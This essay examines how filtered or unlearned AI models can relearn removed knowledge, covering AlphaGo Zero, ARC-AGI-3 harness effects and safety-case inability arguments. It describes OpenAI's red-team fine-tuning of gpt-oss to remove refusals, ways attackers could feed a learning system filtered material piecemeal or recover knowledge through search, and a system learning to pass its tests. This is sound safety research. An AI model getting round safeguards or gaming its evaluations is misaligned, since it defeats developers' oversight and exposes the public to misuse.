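### Go without human games

The best-known agent to regain human knowledge by acting is AlphaGo Zero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its predecessor, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules but no human games. It played against itself, at first with random moves, and trained its network on the results. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 4.9 million games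 in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A version with a larger network played 29 million games in 40 days.

They also trained the same kind of network on human games alone, which gives a rough unfiltered baseline. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within a day. If the self-play games were generated at an even pace, the self-taught player needed at most about 1.6 million of them to match it. The self-taught player also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, but it learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in training. How hard people find something is therefore a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs to learn it.

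The three-day run took about a billion moves, at roughly 200 moves a game. A player taking ten seconds a move would need more than 300 years to make that many. AlphaGo Zero could play so many because a computer applies the rules of Go almost instantly and can run many games at once. The score was also exact, because a program can determine the winner of every game.

The billion moves measure computation. Kakade separates agents that are ignorant of their environment from agents that know it completely and lack only the computation to find a good policy, and gives Go as an example of an environment with simple, known rules. Those rules already determine the best move, so AlphaGo Zero didn't have to observe anything outside its computer, whereas an agent couldn't learn the melting point of a new alloy through self-play.

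Most practical subjects have neither a fast simulator nor an exact score. A simulation of a living cell is an approximation, and an agent that trains in it also learns its errors. When an experiment fails, it is often unclear from the result alone whether the idea was wrong or somebody contaminated the sample. Kakade describes an intermediate case, an autonomous helicopter. Researchers recorded a pilot flying it by remote control and used the recordings to build a model of how it moves, which they could then use for planning. The pilot's skill let them collect data in conditions they couldn't otherwise have reached, so the method still relied on human expertise. Software is probably the subject closest to Go, because an agent can run a program thousands of times and test the results quickly.

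### Counting actions against people

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of machine intelligence from the ARC Prize Foundation that measures how many actions an agent needs in an environment whose rules it has not been told. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors, and the agent can press a few keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. It has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games use no language or cultural symbols, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished.

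A grid like this has $16^{4096}$ possible pictures, a number with more than 4,900 digits, so a bound of $S^2A$ is useless here if each picture counts as a state. People still finish most of the games within minutes, because they see objects and guess at purposes. The foundation ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they didn't get past the introductory levels by luck.

The score compares the agent's actions on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level. If the agent needs at least as many actions as the baseline,

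$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. An agent that beats the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

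The step count includes only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for an hour, or rehearse its moves in a program it has written, without hurting its score. It can therefore save steps by using more compute, and a step count alone doesn't show how much it used.

To limit expense, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that finished at that point would score only 4 percent, so the cutoff hardly changes the ranking. But an agent that would have needed six times the human number gets the same zero as one that would never have finished. A study of how many steps relearning takes would have to let its agents continue past this limit.

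### One set of weights, very different scores

A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent. It passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past the model can still read. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent on ARC Prize's semi-private games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on those games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

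These are the best results for each harness, and they come from different settings for how long the model reasons. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, so the gap is almost as wide. With the Provider Adapter at that setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work the game out again. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history nearly tripled the score on the 25 public games. Other teams went further with harnesses of their own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program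 against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a commercial system that keeps notes for later runs. All four scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Harness | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Reasoning kept, old history summarized | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Rules written as a program | 95.35% | Zeng and colleagues |
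| Note-keeping system, first run without notes | 96.15% | Agno |

The last two results are self-reported. Anyone can study the public games, and the foundation warns that a harness can do well on games its designers know and fail on others. In the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised an older model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger setting to rerun any game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Their score therefore omits the weaker attempt's actions, which a measure of relearning should count.

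Even allowing for all this, the same weights learned at very different rates. The ability to learn from experience depends on the whole system, including the harness and its memory. Testing a filtered model with only one harness is like fine-tuning it at only one learning rate, so the lowest step count over many harnesses is a better estimate of how many steps it needs.

A model can also use notes written by another model. According to Agno, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 percent on the public games by itself and 96.42 percent with notes from GPT-5.6. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that an agent may need few steps of its own if another agent has already taken them and left notes.

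An agent that takes few actions can still be expensive to run. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed, predictable rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. An agent that beats people at these games may still be slow to learn a laboratory technique.

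No verified result seems to have beaten Astra's since. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores. A November paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), reports a score of 16.53 in the official competition, but scores there aren't comparable with Astra's. The competition uses different hidden games, limits the running time to nine hours and allows no network access, so entrants can't call a frontier model on a company's servers.

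### Counting the steps to recovery

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on rules they have never seen, but measuring recovery requires an agent that has lost specific knowledge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) comes closest to providing one, though its purpose was to create a simulated beginner for people to practice teaching. A capable model told to act like a novice tends to slip back into expert answers, so the paper used unlearning to reduce the model's knowledge of Python.

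They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that answered about 85 percent of their multiple-choice questions correctly. They made it unlearn between 10 and 50 percent of the questions on 16 Python topics and tested it on other questions about the same topics. Its score fell to about 75 percent after the lightest unlearning and below 50 percent once they unlearned 40 percent or more. Then they restored the knowledge in two ways:

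- In static training, they fine-tuned the model on the forgotten questions and their answers.
- In coaching, the model answered a question and explained its reasoning, a second model judged the reply, and a third explained the mistake. They fine-tuned the model on this dialogue, and it tried the question again.

Both methods restored only part of the lost score, and the shortfall grew with the amount unlearned. Coaching produced steadier gains, especially after light unlearning. On the topic of exception handling, the model that had unlearned 10 percent started improving within the first few rounds, while those that had unlearned 30 or 50 percent kept scoring low for a long time.

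Coaching changes the weights just as static training does, and the student learns from a coach that already knows the answers instead of discovering them, so it only resembles learning by acting. Song and colleagues don't report how many rounds or training tokens each method needed to reach a given score, so coaching may have done better because it used more training. They also never gave the original model the same fine-tuning, which makes it hard to separate recovered knowledge from new learning.

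*Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) applies unlearning to reinforcement-learning agents. It aims to remove the influence of one environment, with its states, actions, rules and rewards, from an agent that has trained in several. It considers an adversary who watches the agent act and infers what the environment was like. But an agent that can return to the environment can also relearn it by exploring. The number of steps this takes, divided by the number for an agent that never trained there, would be an anamnesis index in steps.

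Nobody seems to have published a count of the steps that a filtered or unlearned language-model agent needs to recover by acting, though such a study may exist. The experiment is easy to design. It needs matched agents built on an unfiltered model, a filtered one and an unlearned one, with the same harness and tools and no search. Lisp would be a suitable, harmless subject, since Roland and colleagues have already removed it from models and a Lisp interpreter evaluates each expression immediately. The researchers would set a threshold in advance, such as solving 80 percent of a fixed set of problems, and count every expression each agent submits until it reaches that threshold, including those in abandoned attempts.

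All the agents should also learn an invented language of similar difficulty that appears in none of their training data. If the unlearned agent is slower there too, unlearning has damaged its general ability to learn. The invented language also shows how many steps an agent needs to learn a language it has never read about. Suppose the unfiltered agent needs 100 steps to learn Lisp, the filtered agent needs 900, and both need about 1,000 for the invented language. Filtering would then have removed about 800 of the roughly 900 steps that reading about Lisp saves. The researchers should also report how many runs never reached the threshold.

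Finding suitable models is the hard part. Nearly all the openly documented filtered models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and much stronger models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. An agent that can't learn by acting at all will miss the threshold with or without filtered training data. The experiment may need a developer willing to train a filtered version of a near-frontier model.

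### From steps to days

The time needed for a given number of steps depends on the length of each step and how many agents share the work. A million steps of 10 seconds each take one agent 116 days. If 1,000 agents divide the steps and perfectly pool what they learn, they finish in under 3 hours.

A simulator makes this kind of sharing easy. As Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, tells students, queries to a simulator are independent, so it doesn't matter which machine makes which query. In most other settings, some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones. With $N$ steps of length $\tau$, $K$ agents, and a share $f$ of the steps that must follow one another,

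$$\text{time} = N\tau\left(f + \frac{1-f}{K}\right)$$

If just 1 percent of the million steps must be done one after another, the 1,000 agents need more than 30 hours instead of 3. Even with unlimited agents, the time can't fall below about 28 hours.

For example, one careful agent needs at most 195 presses to open the six-digit lock. With 1,000 agents, each can try a different combination for the next three digits. They find the first three digits in 3 rounds of simultaneous presses and the last three in another 6, because they must re-enter the digits they already know. That is 9 rounds in total, so 1,000 times as many agents open the lock about 22 times faster.

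More computing also can't speed up physical feedback. A seed germination test takes about a week, so if 1,000 agents each run one test at a time, a million tests take about 19 years. More trays would shorten this, but somebody has to buy, house and tend them, and the cost per step soon matters more than the cost of the agents.

Agents may also repeat each other's work. If 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 untried options at random, they cover only about 632 of them on average, and they need seven or eight rounds to cover them all. Copies of one model may cover fewer, because they tend to choose the same option first. A shared record prevents much of the repetition, but the agents have to read it. If each of the 1,000 writes a note of 100 tokens after every step, each agent has 100,000 tokens to read before its next step.

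## What a claim of inability can rest on when the system can learn

Developers often justify releasing a model with an inability claim, which is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a stated harm. Filtering or unlearning may make this claim true when the model is tested. But relearning can take little training, so the developer also has to consider what the model could learn afterwards.

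### The inability argument, step by step

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold, such as 0.1 percent, during a deployment window, the period in which the system operates. Extending the window requires a new assessment.

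Clymer and colleagues illustrate four kinds of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control) or is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). It is also safe if a reliable security manager says it is (deference). The infant example also illustrates the problem of relearning, perhaps unintentionally, because an infant who can't walk now can learn to.

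Their inability argument for an AI system has six steps:

1. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which the system would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
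4. The fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing even as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as users and the system will be.

Test results support step 3 directly. A developer who stops there is assuming step 5, that nothing that happens to the system later will matter. Clymer and colleagues state this assumption and show how it can fail with the example of a system that can't help with a biological weapon at first, but trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it didn't know. A developer can support step 5 by monitoring the system's capabilities after release, which works only if the weights are secure. Otherwise, the developer has to forecast later improvements and show a comfortable margin of safety. GPT-2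 had such a margin because it was so weak that hardly any addition could have made it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues expect the argument to stop working for much stronger systems. A system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

The most detailed worked example, on cyberattacks, is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It starts from the harm, an unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one of these, the system helps someone without technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a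 practice system and find a hidden string. The evaluators set the passing score from how people at each tier perform, then test the system. They test the easiest attacks first, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer provides evidence that the system doesn't cross a list of capability "red lines".

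The last step, from the test result back to the risk, assumes a fixed system. The score describes the version the evaluators tested, with the tools and prompts they gave it, but the claim is about whatever is running months later. Goemans and colleagues handle later changes outside the test. They want developers to keep up with new techniques for getting more out of models, set conservative thresholds and revise the safety case when new risks appear. They also want an emergency procedure for taking the system offline, which they note can't work for models with open weights.

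### How sure anyone can be

Every step of the argument has to hold, so doubt about one step limits confidence in the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked this out for a fragment of the cyber argument with seven components. If the components are independent and the developer has the same confidence $p$ in each, overall confidence is $p^7$. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, the developer needs

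$$p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3 percent confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to reach, especially for components that depend on judgments about the future. The step about later learning is one of these. A developer who is 80 percent sure of it can't be more than 80 percent sure of the conclusion, however good the tests were. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. A developer can also make a weaker claim and hold it with more confidence.

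Feakins and colleagues have a more basic criticism. They think AI safety cases mostly argue that a system is safe because the developer tested it before release and found no problem. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they argue that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and they keep the safety case up to date until the engine is retired. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to pretraining as one kind of decision that AI safety cases tend to leave out. Under their approach, a pretraining filter and a record of what it removed would be evidence in their own right.

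A record of what the filter removed would improve most AI safety cases, but it only describes what the model started without. The developer would still have to measure how much effort it would take to put the knowledge back. Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI system can acquire new abilities in service. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases rely on stable systems, whereas the risks of an AI system shift with fine-tuning and with the software around the model. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when the model changes.

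### When the system learns in use

Developers today usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the version that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which the weights keep changing while people use the system. Its example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from customers. It gets better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have good reasons. Six months later, the test report no longer describes the system in use, even though nobody has attacked it.

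The Oxford piece proposes that developers log every update and set drift bounds, which limit how far the system may move from its tested version before they have to test it again. It also proposes that regulators attach an expiry date to each test result. None of these remedies is fully developed, according to the piece. A drawback of constant testing is that the system can learn from the tests how to pass them.

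*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a 2026 series on a web forum, applies this reasoning to filtering. Until now, a hosted model's weights have not changed after its developer finished making it safe. A system that learns in use could learn the material that the developer filtered out. The developer could screen what the system learns from, but a malicious user could feed it the material one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a whole fine-tuning dataset. According to the post, the risk is much smaller if updates are bounded, so the system can't drift arbitrarily far from the tested version, and legible, so people can read them. If the system stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what it kept as well as what it saw. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, therefore recommends research that makes learning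 through text more competitive with learning through weights.

One reply is that there is still time, since the Oxford piece itself says that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey of safety researchers, which its organizers call low-effort. Five of the seven who answered the question thought it less than 50 percent likely that agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years, but the seven estimates were up to 70 percentage points apart. One respondent thought filtering already matters less when agents can search. Two others thought it would still shape a model's early concepts and tendencies, and another suggested filtering at the point where the agent learns. Everyone who answered expected continual learning to create more openings for adversarial fine-tuning.

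The reply about timing is weaker than it seems, because an agent can improve without any change to its weights. The Oxford piece sets memory aside on the grounds that someone can always delete a harmful document. But the work on agents' notes showed that deleting a note leaves in place the summaries the agent based on it. A test run with an empty memory may also be weak evidence of what an agent with a year of notes can do. One respondent to the survey suggested that developers' internal agents may already use code and written instructions to share a lot of what they learn.

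### A claim with limits

No developer can show that a system will never be able to do something. A more defensible claim is that a specified actor, with specified access, cannot bring the system to a specified level of performance within a specified learning budget before a specified date. The learning budget is the compute, data, tools, interaction steps and time that the actor can use to teach the system.

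Each limit rules out a different way for the claim to become false unnoticed. A claim about novices doesn't cover a laboratory with a machine-learning team, and a claim about people who can only send prompts stops applying when somebody steals the weights. Without a stated performance level, nobody can tell whether a partly recovered model makes the claim false. The claim also needs a date, because otherwise it covers all future methods.

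In symbols, let $C(t)$ be the least cost at time $t$ of bringing the system to the stated performance with the stated access, and let $B$ be the learning budget. The claim is that

$$C(t) > B \quad \text{for every } t \text{ up to the stated date } T$$

Since any measured cost is only an upper bound on $C(t)$, the claim needs a margin between the cheapest known recovery and the budget. The limits also depend on how the developer offers the system:

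| | Open weights, funded actor | Hosted model, frozen weights, no search | Hosted agent with memory, tools and weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, permanently | Prompts and replies | Tasks that the agent can learn from |
| Learning budget | Millions of dollars of compute, plus text and staff | The text that a customer can supply | Interaction steps since the last test |
| Who can stop the learning | Nobody | The provider | The provider |
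| When the claim ends | On a date forecast at release | When the provider changes the model or its tools | At the next scheduled test |

### Open weights and a funded actor

The clearest precedent for testing a system after it has learned is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained its own model towards harmful capability and measured the result. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

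The test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who can't train a model of similar quality from scratch. This threat model specifies the actor, the access and much of the learning budget.

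Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero and hardly reduced its general abilities. For biology, they then continued reinforcement learning with a web browser and with questions and data from the field. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. They used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Having several copies of the model vote on each biology answer didn't raise the score further.

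The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it beat o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, on only one of the internal biology tests, and by a single point. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

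The test gives more support to the claim that the model's general ability is limited than to the claim that it lacks biology knowledge. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between it and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict the experiments with strict filters, because halving the data still leaves a great deal of text. It does mean the release decision rested on how weak the model remained after training.

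A developer would find it much harder to support the same claim with filtering alone. Computing for the recovery experiments cost tens of dollars at most, and an attacker with a seven-figure budget could easily afford even tens of thousands for good training text. Filtering could support a claim about an attacker with a thousand dollars and no suitable text. For a well-funded attacker, the claim has to rest on what the model still can't do after the attacker has restored the knowledge.

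The gpt-oss test also has limits. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and examined other approaches only briefly. The threat model sets no end date, although the weights are permanently public and fine-tuning methods will improve. The definition of High also concerns how much a model helps and contains no learning budget, so the test's designers chose one. Finding out whether developers' current safety frameworks and system cards state a learning budget would require checking each document, but the gpt-oss threat model shows that such a statement can be short.

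### A hosted model with frozen weights and no search

Unless the provider sells fine-tuning, a customer can teach a hosted model only through the prompt, and the model loses what it learned when the session ends. In that case, the developer can base a claim of inability on closed-book tests that the model can't pass by using shortcuts. A filtered model is preferable for these tests because prompts may bring out knowledge that a model has merely suppressed. Open-book tests then measure how much the model can do when given the best public text.

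A customer can add search to a model even if the provider's product doesn't include it. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent around a model. Such an agent could run its own searches, paste the results into the prompt, and save notes from one session for use in the next. If it finds the relevant text, it can recover much of what unlearning removed, as the experiments on tool-mediated recovery showed. Evaluators therefore have to build and test such an agent themselves, unless the provider can reliably detect and block this kind of use.

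The evidence in this case is probably the strongest of the three, but it supports only the narrow claim that the model won't supply the missing knowledge from memory. It doesn't show that the model is useless to someone who gives it the right papers. The claim lapses when the provider adds a search tool, sells fine-tuning or replaces the model. If somebody steals the weights, the open-weight case applies, and the provider won't have planned for it.

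### A hosted agent that keeps learning

When an agent has memory, tools and weight updates, a test on release day measures only its starting ability. To support a claim of inability, the developer needs learning curves. Evaluators would let the agent work under realistic conditions, test it at intervals, and count the interaction steps it took to reach each level of ability. The claim would then hold for a certain number of steps after the last test. No such curve seems to exist yet for a model with filtered training data.

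The claim lasts much less time if customers share what the agent learns. Suppose the agent showed no worrying improvement in 50,000 steps, and each step takes ten seconds. If each customer's agent learns separately, a single agent needs almost six days of continuous work to reach 50,000 steps. If 1,000 agents work at once and pool everything they learn in one set of weights, they reach that total in about eight minutes. Parallel agents don't always pool their experience this efficiently, but a provider that shares updates between customers should assume that they will reach it quickly.

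Regular testing is also difficult. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains that an agent's memory may contain months of connected experience, which evaluators can hardly imitate before release. They could instead test copies of the working agent at regular intervals, but this would take a lot of resources. The post suggests that companies may keep agents with unbounded updates mostly to themselves and offer the public frozen snapshots, which they can test. This would return a provider to the easier case of a fixed system, at least for its customers.

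Otherwise, the provider can hold back updates until they pass a test, restrict what enters shared memory, and return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. These measures are sensible, but a system that is safe only because of them isn't incapable of the harm. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the provider is making a control argument, and should support it with evidence that the measures work against people who try to get around them.

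### How long the claim lasts

A developer can estimate how quickly a margin will shrink. Let $M$ be the cost of the cheapest recovery that researchers have found, divided by the learning budget, and suppose that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of $r$ every year. The margin then lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln r}$$

years. If recovery costs 20 times the budget and the cost falls threefold a year, $t$ is about 2.7 years.

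The threefold rate is an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes it to a 2024 paper by Ho and coauthors, and adds that the price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They describe their estimates of algorithmic progress as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes a rate of about sixfold a year to Ho and coauthors' 2025 work.

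The last column of this table allows for a cheaper method that the researchers missed, by assuming that the true cost on the day of the test was already a fifth of the cheapest recovery they found:

| What falls each year | Yearly factor | How long a 20-fold margin lasts | If the true cost was already 5 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed, earlier estimate | 3 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
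| The same, plus cheaper hardware | 3.9 | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| Compute needed, later estimate | 6 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| The same, plus cheaper hardware | 7.8 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |

The hardware rows apply when the developer states the budget in dollars, and the other rows when it is an amount of compute.

These rates may not hold for relearning. Researchers estimated them for training whole models, which is mostly pretraining, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly the cost of restoring filtered knowledge falls. Ho and colleagues also assume that a single number describes a model's capability, so their result is weak evidence about any one narrow subject. Relearning costs might fall faster, because few people have tried to reduce them. They might fall more slowly if most of the expense is in collecting text or in laboratory practice, because better training algorithms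 do little to reduce either.

The cost of relearning can also fall suddenly. A developer who had tested RMU only at a low learning rate would have lost a 20-fold margin as soon as somebody tried a higher one. The formula is best used to set the latest date for a new test, with an earlier test if somebody publishes a cheaper method first. With open weights, the developer can learn from a new test that the claim has expired, but nobody can withdraw the model.

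### Objections and replies

Nobody has proved a minimum cost of relearning, so even a large margin might not be real, and the bounded claim doesn't remove this problem. A developer can reply that the actor also has to find an efficient method. Under Clymer and colleagues' sixth step, the red team only has to be competitive with the people it is defending against. OpenAI's researchers, with their own training system and a large budget, probably met that standard for most attackers in 2025. The reply is weaker against a state, which may hold private data that the evaluators lack, as Goemans and colleagues warn. It is also weaker for open weights, because one person can find an efficient method and publish it for everyone. The red team then has to compete with the best of all the people who will work on the model before the stated date.

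The developer's own red team may also not look very hard for ways to recover the removed knowledge. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that regulators can weigh it against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Whatever the document is called, it seems worthwhile to pay outsiders to find the easiest way to recover the knowledge.

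Proxy tasks may also miss practical skill. A model can answer every question about a laboratory method while its user still ruins the samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) addresses this gap with a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with real laboratory work. According to the paper, frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests don't show whether a novice can draw out that expertise and use it in a long, complicated task. Earlier studies of hands-on work were rare, and they had at most ten participants or covered only short periods. The researchers preregistered the trial, fixed the statistical analysis before learning the group assignments, and used independent adjudication. The paper describes it as the largest public randomized trial of its kind.

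A trial like this measures how much better people do with the model than without it, which is what matters most for misuse. It could support an inability claim for a model with high test scores, if novices still fail at the bench, or undermine the claim for a model with modest scores. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so a developer can't rely on it for much stronger ones, and each new trial takes far longer than a benchmark run. It also studied people who used models as assistants, while the relearning experiments study people who retrain them. To cover both, researchers would have to give one group of novices a filtered model that somebody had already retrained.

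What the actor could do without the model also matters. If other open models already provide the same help, releasing one more adds little risk, and a claim that the system "cannot" help is stricter than necessary. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss, because another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say they underestimated the other models by not giving them the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison errs toward overstating the risk gpt-oss adds.

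The argument becomes less reassuring when every developer uses it. Five releases that each improve on the best open model by 3 points raise the level by 15 points, although each looked marginal on its own. A developer can guard against this by comparing how well the actor performs with the model against both the best alternative available at release and a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine. The first comparison shows what this release adds, and the second shows how much all the releases have added together.

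Developers can answer several of these objections by not relying on inability alone. A provider that hosts its model can filter the training data, screen prompts and replies, and monitor for suspicious accounts and close them. Suppose that screening and account monitoring each miss 10 percent of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of attempts get past both, but if the same trick defeats both, 10 percent still do. Layers therefore help most when they fail for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining data filtering with circuit breaking failed once an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. Most of the layers also work only if the provider keeps the weights private, so hardly any remain for an open model.

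Repeated testing helps with changes that the developer can't predict. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke their approval when it doesn't. Goemans and colleagues think this could fail because harm may happen faster than anyone can notice and respond, or because developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A stated end date helps with the second problem, because the developer has to present new evidence to keep the system running, rather than wait for someone to show that the old evidence has failed.
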